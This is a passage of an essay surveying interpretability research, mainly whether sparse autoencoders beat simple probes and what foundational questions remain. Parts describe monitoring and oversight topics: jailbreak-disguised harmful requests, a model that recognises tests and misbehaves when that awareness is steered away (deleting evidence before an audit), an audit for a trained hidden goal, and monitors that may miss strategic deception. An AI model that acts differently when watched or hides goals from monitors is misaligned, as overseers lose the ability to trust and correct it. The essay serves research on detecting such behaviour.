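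Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to succeed. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly been too quick to believe promising results. Each time, the advantage of SAEs disappeared once they worked harder on a simpler method.

### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had designed two of the three improved SAEs, published disappointing results of its own in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). They also included innocent prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

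They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different disguises. They expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar examples and SAE probes to do better on new ones.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new examples. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

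Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of examples, but by 0.048 on the new ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered mostly on the new examples, so a team that checked only familiar ones would have missed the problem.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now and suggested that the whole field had over-invested in it. Its reasons went beyond one experiment and included the other negative results on steering, probing and forgetting, known flaws in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding tasks where SAEs were clearly better.

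Marks, who had worked on sparse feature circuits, objected that probing doesn't test whether an SAE divides activations into the right concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe that uses only a few latents might not generalize better to new examples. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from harmful intent, so an SAE could find that concept correctly and still fail the test. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if ordinary probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

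Marks seems right about the scientific question, and the DeepMind researcher seems right about the practical one. The probing results are good evidence about how useful SAEs are, but weak evidence about whether their latents match the concepts a model uses.

### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives the team's account of what went wrong. The team had taken up SAEs because they might offer a readable version of any activation, which would make much of interpretability easier. It didn't think it had learned much in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could do this.

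Those six months ended in April 2024, when the team published its Gated SAE. By the usual measures, the team was doing very well. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team found that nothing broke at larger sizes and that some designs had lower reconstruction error. But a lower error was hard to interpret if it was still well above zero, because nobody knew how low it had to be for SAEs to be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

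The DeepMind team now thinks it would have made much faster progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that researchers use to check whether a method brings them closer to their real goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince you that you were closer to that goal. Reconstruction error is just as measurable, but reducing it doesn't meet this standard.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to suppress test awareness in a current model that recognises tests.

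Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before an audit. It took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80 percent of cases it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then looked for directions in its activations that might represent this awareness and subtracted them while the model ran. Ten of the directions were SAE latents, and the other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They computed each of these four by subtracting the activation at the end of one prompt from the activation at the end of the other, which is difference-in-means with one example on each side.

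Every direction tested made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. Subtracting random SAE latents of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehavior wasn't simply the result of damaging the model. According to Google DeepMind, the best method was a direction from a single pair of one-sentence prompts, which anyone could have written without an SAE.

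This is a good example of a proxy task but a weaker argument against SAEs. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by trial and error and scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so the comparison wasn't well controlled. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, Anthropic reported that at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from the fictional and real pair, and another was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. The researchers had chosen that latent because it became more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. They couldn't have discovered the concept that way with a pair of prompts, because they would have had to suspect it before writing them.

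Success on a proxy task may also fail to carry over to the next model. Tim Hua, who had worked on similar steering experiments, noted that Anthropic later used such steering directions on Claude Opus 4.5. The model mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. He suspected that Anthropic's new training had made good behaviour depend less on noticing a test. Google DeepMind warned about a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it should lie. Such a detector would do very well on an easy set of examples but miss any real strategic deception.

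### Finding things nobody was looking for

Google DeepMind still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. It thinks SAEs help when researchers don't know what to look for, but that once they do, they are better off building a dataset about it.

In the best-known example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks, who took part in this work, later said that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. The investigators had access to that data, and Google DeepMind pointed out that a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. A real hidden goal might be harder to find this way.

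A second example seems stronger. Researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up came across some latents that activate on people and things the model knows facts about, and others that activate on those it doesn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nobody had trained the SAE to find self-knowledge, and the change in behaviour is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a latent.

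An SAE also helped Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data during the same project that turned them against SAE research. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before making its comparison, which helped the ordinary probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults without an SAE, by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe gave its highest scores. An SAE is therefore not the only way to find such faults, though Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks without one.

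Marks thought discovery accounted for only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability. He was more interested in removing a concept from a model when no labelled data isolates it. In his team's example, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The team used SAE latents to remove the gender information without examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that this meant the task was easier than he had thought, but he still believed the approach would help where there are no such words to delete.

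Evidence from 2026 is somewhat more favorable to SAEs. Besides the improved steering results, Anthropic has used SAEs to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and used SAE latents for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. That suggests Anthropic's researchers find SAEs worth using on their best models, but it doesn't show that SAEs work better than simpler methods.

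### Did the tests have to wait?

Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results in October 2023. The three comparisons came 15 to 17 months later.

| Test | Published | Months after October 2023 | Newer tools it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and detection (Wu and colleagues) | January 2025 | 15 | Gemma 2, Gemma Scope and its labels, a cheap language model to write examples |
| Probing (Kantamneni and colleagues) | February 2025 | 16 | Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope |
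| Harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | March 2025 | 17 | Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope with extra training on chat |

Gemma Scope came out in the summer of 2024, so nobody could have run these exact tests during the first nine months or so. Some of that wait was probably unavoidable for steering and for detecting harmful intent, because testing either one requires a model that follows instructions well, and the first public SAEs were for models too small to do so.

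Researchers could have started probing with SAEs almost at once, because they had been training linear probes since at least 2016 and SAEs for two small public models existed by the autumn of 2023. That year, one group in a training programme compared several ways of finding concepts and found that subtracting averages worked very well for both classification and steering. A member later recalled that the group had left out SAEs because people were only just discovering them. If the group had added SAEs a few months later, it would have had an early version of AxBench.

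Two results suggest that much of the work on the size and sparsity of SAEs wasn't needed to learn what they are good for. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to their probes, across sizes from about 16,000 latents to a million. Before that, SAE enthusiasts could have dismissed a bad result from 2023 by saying that the dictionaries were too small. Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering worked about as well with more active latents as with fewer. Both comparisons used only Gemma Scope, so they don't show how the SAEs of 2023 would have done.

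The tests didn't depend on new people or large budgets either. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both DeepMind SAE designs in 2024 and both negative probing studies in 2025. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment within a day on a single server with high-end AI chips.

Researchers knew to compare SAEs with simpler methods, since such comparisons are routine in machine learning, but they mostly worked on something else. They also had early reasons to distrust reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues knew in 2023 that they had no satisfactory measure of success, and Gao and colleagues warned in June 2024 that a useless SAE could get an ideal score. A defender of the serial-time view could reply that the field had to spend a year on reconstruction before it learned to distrust it, but these early doubts count against that reply.

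The wait for suitable models and SAEs explains at most about nine of the 15 to 17 months, and only for some of the tests. The rest of the delay isn't evidence that the tests had to wait for earlier work. It also doesn't show that a larger field would have learned the answer sooner, because newcomers could have joined everyone else in trying to improve reconstruction. In early 2024, one or two people comparing SAEs with linear probes would probably have taught the field more about how useful SAEs are than another team designing a better SAE.

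## Which foundational questions did the growth leave open?

A few people can settle in a few months whether SAEs beat a simple probe, once they decide to test it. It's much less obvious what would settle the foundational questions. Olah raised some of them in his 2023 note, before most of the field's growth, and others in an essay he co-wrote in 2020.

### Three claims from 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The list imitates three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two, but his third was badly wrong, and Olah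 and colleagues accepted that their own claims might be false too.

Some of the researchers' best evidence came from neurons in an image network that respond to curves. The images that activated each neuron most strongly contained curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated such an image, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. They had found similar curve detectors in four networks, but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

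They also admitted that researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that interpretability even had "the right definitions".

In January 2025, 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits listed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). They split the work of explaining a network into three steps: divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. They found open problems at every step, including the first, although the 2020 claims had supposedly identified the parts. Despite the effort that had gone into SAEs, they thought the field needed clearer concepts, and they knew of no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The lack of a definition weakens the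 second claim as well as the first, because a circuit made of features can't be better defined than the features are.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the third claim more precise by distinguishing a weak form of universality from a strong one. If two models both get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, sharing that sequence of steps supports weak universality, while strong universality also requires them to represent Texas in much the same way. Barez and colleagues think the weak form has decent support, because researchers keep finding similar features and circuits in different models. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of how similar two models' activations are, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak form holds, even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to another.

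Superposition, which blocked much of the work Olah described in 2023, is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are the usual evidence for it, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result showing that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers got past the obstacle with a tool that assumes superposition, without establishing that large language models use it.

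### What is a feature?

Goodfellow's complaint still applies to the field's central term, "feature". *Zoom In* defines a feature in its glossary as any function that turns an input into a single number, but in its first claim a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out a different inconsistency. Researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the model, such as a neuron or direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the bridge itself.

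Definitions of "feature" haven't converged since. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, much as researchers did in 2020. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for an SAE's latents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects how the model expresses it. They deliberately leave the structure's shape open.

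Because these definitions differ, two researchers could agree about every measurement of a network and still disagree about how many features it has. Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active whenever a text mentions the bridge, but switching it off never changes what the model does. The latent is a feature under the definition in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, but not under Barez and colleagues' definition. Or suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Barez and colleagues could count the circle as one feature, whereas someone who accepts only directions as features would have to count something else.

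Barez and colleagues' definition is good because it requires an experiment, but it doesn't pick out a single structure for each concept. In their example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. That direction may not be the whole refusal feature, because the model may also represent refusal in other layers or in a more complicated shape that nobody has found yet. Barez and colleagues also cite a more radical suggestion from 2024, that features may not always exist as separate objects and may instead emerge from how circuits operate. That would reverse the order of the 2020 claims, in which features come first and circuits connect them.

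Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers can make progress even with confused concepts, and the work on SAEs and circuits supports this. But the field is not much closer to settling how to define those concepts than it was in 2020. It has more definitions, and more careful ones, but no way to choose between them, and no experiment could settle the choice until researchers agree on what a definition is for.

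### Are features single directions?

It is clearer what became of the claim that features correspond to directions. By 2021, some researchers had also assumed that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning that a single direction can represent it. This suits a feature like positive sentiment, where the network only needs to record how much of it there is.

A single direction doesn't suit the days of the week. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days at opposite ends, although Monday comes right after Sunday. A circle keeps them next to each other. With the days spaced evenly around it, about 51 degrees apart, moving forward three days means turning by about 154 degrees, whichever day you start from. But a point on a circle takes two numbers to describe, so a single direction can't represent it.

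Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent weekdays and months in circles. Sharkey and colleagues count this among three results, from 2023 and 2024, that refuted the one-dimensional version of the claim. An earlier hint came from a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic that clocks use. Researchers found in 2023 that the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which use waves and so also involve circles.

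Defenders of directions then clarified that a representation is linear if concepts combine by addition and a stronger concept has a longer arrow. This definition allows features with more than one dimension. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong claim, that all concepts work this way, is false for some models. The weak claim, that some concepts do, has plenty of support, because linear probes and steering wouldn't work otherwise. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a "useful approximation" in some settings but not a universal law. Besides circles, they list features spread over several interacting subspaces (flat slices of the activations, such as lines or planes) and representations that depend on nonlinear steps.

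Researchers now know that not all features are single directions, which answers the question as it stood in 2020. But anyone who builds a monitor out of directions still needs to know how common the exceptions are in the model they care about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains one problem the exceptions can cause. If a concept fills a subspace of several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions for it, each of which captures only part of the concept. With the circle of weekdays, for example, a probe trained to separate Monday from Thursday and one trained to separate Wednesday from Saturday would find different directions, and both would be correct but incomplete.

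### Do SAEs find the network's own units?

Researchers could only ask this question seriously once SAEs worked on language models, in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. In larger dictionaries, one latent for base64 became three and then many more. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a small SAE might have one latent for "bank", while a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks. That is probably an improvement, but a larger SAE can also have latents that merely detect a particular word in any context. If latents are the network's real units, researchers need a way to tell which dictionary size shows them.

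Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is more harmful. It happens because an SAE can often reduce its sparsity penalty by merging two directions that should be separate. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two arrows of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE that has learned both arrows can reconstruct the activation with two latents, each at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2α. If the arrow for the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two, that latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly at a strength of 1.41. The penalty is then 1.41α, so training favours this solution.

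The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", although the word starts with S. You can detect this by training an ordinary probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe detects the concept but the latent doesn't activate. Without this check, a latent can look like a good detector while missing many cases. This would be dangerous for a latent meant to detect deception, since it might miss the kinds of deception that are distinctive enough to have their own latents.

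An SAE's latents also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes in the seed. But two SAEs can be equally good at reconstruction and still have different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the latents themselves, using SAEs trained on the same model and data with different seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared across seeds.

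The same problem appeared in three models and with several SAE designs. TopK, one of the most successful improvements of 2024, was less stable than the original design even at the same sparsity, but few people were checking stability at the time.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the other 70 percent of latents are more than noise. It estimates, for each latent, how likely a similar one is to reappear in another SAE. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones responded to rare surface details of the text and made little difference individually, but together the unstable latents reflected subspaces that did reappear from one SAE to the next.

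The earlier drawing of three arrows shows how this can happen. Suppose a network uses a plane to represent something, such as the days of the week. One SAE covers the plane with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another, trained with a different seed, puts them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane by combining the two nearest arrows. Each arrow is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other set, so a researcher who compares latents will find none in common, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

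Readable latents don't settle the matter either. Sharkey and colleagues mention that people can often find a plausible meaning for an arbitrarily chosen direction, which researchers knew about image networks by 2014. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got latents that seemed interpretable. The same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single set of basic parts that every good analysis would find.

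There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that an SAE recovers the network's true features. Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if training is sure to recover the true one, apart from the order and scale of its entries. This holds when the arrows are close enough to right angles with one another. When they are crowded together, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think crowding is probably unavoidable in large language models. They advise researchers to treat an SAE's latents as one valid approximation rather than as the true features. A few groups have instead tried fine-tuning the network to keep the arrows further apart.

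The growth of the field seems to have helped answer this foundational question. In 2023, researchers could reasonably hope that a good enough SAE would reveal a network's real units. By 2026 they had good evidence that individual latents often aren't those units, and they could ask the better question of which subspaces appear whatever the seed. Many of the people who found this out were newcomers, judging by publication dates, which are only a rough guide to when somebody joined a field. Chanin, Paulo and Engels didn't work on *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* or the first SAE papers, and they published these results in 2024 and 2025. Belrose, however, had been publishing on the insides of language models since at least 2023.

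### Does a behaviour have one correct explanation?

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, when a cruder circuit for choosing between Mary and John scored at least as well as their full one. In other cases, teams have explained the same phenomenon differently. Sharkey and colleagues give an example in which researchers published competing accounts between 2023 and 2025. They also describe a study in which people tried to interpret directions in a language model by reading the texts that most activated each one. People gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from.

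Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several different circuits can fit the same behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* explains why the usual experiment can't rule this out. If patching a set of heads changes the output, those heads can affect the behaviour. But the model may not need them, because other heads may be able to do the same job, and a different circuit might pass the same test. In the paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the experiment had established, for example by calling something "the" circuit. The paper attributes this to the field's immature terminology rather than bad experiments, and some of the gap depends on how literally you read words like "encodes".

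Researchers can also make an explanation fit by being too flexible about how they read the network. Suppose you claim that a model adds 27 and 35 by first working out that there is a 1 to carry. To test this, you train a second network to find the carried 1 in the model's activations. If that network is powerful enough, it can recover 27 and 35 from the activations and work out the carry itself, so your test will succeed even if the model never carries anything. You could "find" the steps of any other method of addition in the same way. Denis Sutter and colleagues made the general point in 2025 that any algorithm fits a network if there is no limit on how the explanation may be mapped onto it.

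The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This rules out the cheating, but it assumes that the network represents the steps linearly. We have just seen that networks don't always do that, so a test this strict may reject the right explanation. If the test allows too much flexibility, though, it accepts every explanation, and nobody seems to have a principled way of choosing how much to allow.

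*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes asking how unique an explanation has to be for a particular purpose. Classifying inputs as harmful or harmless only requires keeping the two groups on opposite sides of a boundary, which many different descriptions of the activations can do. Steering may only require the right subspace. Editing one fact without disturbing others is the most demanding case, because it requires isolating individual elements. Similarly, Miller and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there is no best circuit until researchers say what they want to know.

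The question is therefore much sharper than it was in 2022, because researchers can now say what kind of uniqueness they need and what evidence would establish it. Much of this progress came from ideas outside the field. The paper argues for combining interpretability with causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that studies when data can reveal the hidden variables that produced them. It also cites work from 1999 showing that methods like these can't identify a unique answer without further assumptions. As with shrinkage, the mathematics existed decades before interpretability researchers needed it.

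### What do SAEs leave out?

SAE reconstructions made a one-layer model worse at predicting text in 2023, and they still did so for GPT-4 in 2024. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which SAE reconstructions lowered GPT-2 small's performance by 10 percent when the SAE was trained on data from the task, and by 40 percent when it was trained on general text.

The part an SAE misses could be harmless noise, or it could contain concepts that matter. In 2024, in separate work from their study of circles, Engels and colleagues tested this by trying to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, using only a linear formula. Pure noise would be unpredictable, but they could predict much of the error's size and direction, so SAEs must be missing something systematic.

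From this, researchers knew there was something to look for, but not what it was. Some of it may be concepts that were too rare in the training data. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them. Some of it may be structure that doesn't fit a sum of separate arrows. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the error terms in circuits made of latents contain "everything else", so a circuit that relies heavily on them doesn't explain much.

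Researchers have learned less about this question than about the latents themselves. Barez and colleagues list five kinds of trouble with SAEs, from dead latents to identifiability, and all of them concern the dictionary an SAE learns rather than the part of the activation it misses. That may be because a researcher can look at the texts that activate a latent, while the error isn't divided into pieces she could examine one by one. For safety, however, the missing part is at least as worrying. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on reconstructions did noticeably worse on new kinds of harmful requests, so SAEs lose some information that a monitor would need.

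### A workspace inside Claude

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate, unconscious parts, and that we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that many other parts can read. The most ambitious conceptual proposal of 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), argues that the representations Claude can put into words form a similar workspace. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

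Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They calculate how a tiny change in a layer's activation would affect the model's scores for every word, then average the result over a thousand prompts. Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score for "lemon" by 0.6 in a recipe, by 0.3 in a poem and not at all in a tax form, for an average of 0.3. Averaging filters out what is peculiar to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to say the word. Each word (strictly, each token) gets its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

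In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts, each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. Even so, swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for swapping the outside part, scaled to the same strength.

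As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that directions chosen for their effect on words also affect what the model says. Their other experiments are more informative. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the lens, although neither the sentence nor Claude's output mentioned fruit. They also found that the model still spoke fluently with the J-space suppressed but struggled with more complex reasoning, a result that the way they chose the directions did not guarantee.

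If this holds up, it may be the first good candidate for one of the larger structures that Olah hoped in 2023 to find, the equivalent of an organ rather than a cell. But it does little to answer the older questions. The J-space is built from single directions that add up, so it relies on the view of features that other researchers were qualifying. Because there are more of these directions than dimensions, they don't give a unique description of an activation, and Gurnee and colleagues had to choose a limit on how many to use, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The J-space also never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations, so it leaves out most of what happens inside the model. The lens only covers concepts that fit into a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend it.

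Newcomers don't seem to have led this work. Gurnee had been publishing on probes since at least 2023, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who discussed the work with outside reviewers, was one of the main developers of the circuit-tracing method. But two neuroscientists did contribute. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in May and June 2026, during which Anthropic's researchers changed their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. Amodei had suggested that neuroscientists switch to interpretability, but Dehaene and Naccache were able to help without switching.

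The table shows the state of these questions, and of Olah's questions about universality, superposition and larger structures, before and after the growth.

| Question | Year posed | State in 2023 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a feature? | 2020 | Several definitions, none agreed | Unmoved: more careful definitions, but no way to choose between them |
| Are features single directions? | 2020 | The usual assumption, with the first counterexamples | Answered: some are and some aren't, but nobody knows how common the exceptions are |
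| Do SAEs find the network's own units? | 2023 | A hope based on readable latents in small models | Largely answered for individual latents: often not. Sharpened into asking which subspaces reappear across seeds |
| Does a behaviour have one correct explanation? | 2022 | Rival circuits could score about equally well | Sharpened: the answer depends on which mappings and which purpose researchers have in mind |
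| What do SAEs leave out? | 2023 | A known gap in a one-layer model | Sharpened in 2024: much of the error is predictable, but its contents are mostly unknown |
| Do the same features and circuits recur across models? | 2020 | Probably to some extent, with the best evidence from image models | Sharpened: similar algorithms do recur, but evidence for matching representations is fragile |
| Do language models use superposition? | 2020 | Shown in toy models and widely assumed in language models | Mostly unmoved: still a hypothesis for large language models |
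| Do language models have larger structures, like organs? | 2023 | Superposition made them hard to look for | Sharpened: one candidate, in Claude |

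## Did small groups working on foundations get further?

Most people who joined the field used the existing concepts, such as SAEs and circuits. A few small groups suspected that researchers were dividing networks into the wrong parts, or lacked a good standard for an explanation, and tried to replace those concepts. They are a useful comparison because they worked in the same years as everyone else. Their proposals for what a part of a network is and what counts as an explanation are clearer than the rest of the field's. But they have mostly tested these proposals on small models, and researchers outside the groups haven't adopted any of the proposals as a standard.

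### Splitting the weights

An SAE splits up a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed splitting up the weights instead, because the weights determine the computation. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

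Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and doubles both. The obvious way to split it is to have one part double the first number and another double the second. Now suppose that only two inputs ever arrive, (1, 1) for Texas and (1, −1) for jazz. The obvious split needs both parts every time. But there is another split:

- Part A adds the two numbers and writes the total in both positions.
- Part B subtracts the second number from the first, writes the difference in the first position and writes its negative in the second.

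| Input | Part A | Part B | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Jazz (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

A and B still add up to a layer that doubles everything, but each input now needs only one of them. This split is better only because of the inputs the network receives, so a researcher who looked at the weights alone would have no reason to prefer it.

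Braun and colleagues tried APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including the 2022 toy model of superposition, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But it used a lot of computing power and was sensitive to its settings. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a version that needed less computing power. Each of its parts reads one direction and writes one direction, as A and B do, and a second network learns to predict which parts are needed for each input. SPD worked on slightly larger models than APD could handle.

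### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed every layer of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of those parameters were in the layers, and they left the rest, the tables that represent the model's vocabulary, as they were. Their new method, VPD, has a stricter test of which parts of the model an input needs. Suppose one part raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. A test that only removed them together would call both unnecessary, because the score would stay the same, even though removing either one alone would change it. Under VPD, switching off the unneeded parts in any combination, fully or partly, must not change the output. SPD tried random combinations, whereas VPD also searches for the most damaging ones and trains against them.

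This requirement also rules out using a separate part for every text in the training data, each of which reproduces the network's output on that text. Such a lookup table would score perfectly without explaining anything, much like an SAE with an unlimited dictionary. It fails VPD's requirement because the parts would interfere with one another when switched on together.

VPD found about 10,000 parts in the model, which needs about 205 of them for a typical token. Many of the parts respond to a recognisable kind of text. The method also works on attention, where SAEs and transcoders have not worked well. In one layer, two parts are enough to capture general attention to the previous token, even though this behaviour is spread across several heads.

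VPD still has serious weaknesses. With only the needed parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. This is respectable for a new method, since VPD replaces the weights in all four layers of its model, and OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored 10 percent on this measure when it replaced one layer. In the strict test, the damaging combination found after 20 steps of searching changes the model's predictions moderately, but the one found after 160 steps destroys them. Some parts that VPD labels as unneeded must therefore matter in combination.

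Bushnaq and colleagues' framework defines what to look for, but it raises other foundational questions. They aren't sure how much robustness to demand, because requiring perfect robustness could rule out explanations that most people would accept. They also have no general measure of how simple a part is, and they haven't yet explained how parts interact inside the network's nonlinear steps.

The researchers nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a forum post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A reader doubted whether it would find the circuits that matter most for safety, because VPD relies on parts being needed only some of the time, and a deceptive model might use those circuits on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find a part that is needed on nearly every token, but conceded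 that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them all the time.

Two later projects reduced the computing that decomposition requires or carried it out at a larger scale. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only what a model uses for a chosen set of inputs and left the rest as one piece. Extracting what the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7 percent of the computing used for the full decomposition.

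They then turned to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, which had learned that Python programmers abbreviate "numpy" to "np" and "pandas" to "pd". When they swapped the output directions of the parts they had identified for each abbreviation, the model gave each library the other's abbreviation, with almost no effect on other text. This is good evidence that they had found the right parts, because the method had not been trained to make such swaps possible. But a short memorised phrase is an easy case, and they acknowledge that fully decomposing a leading model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

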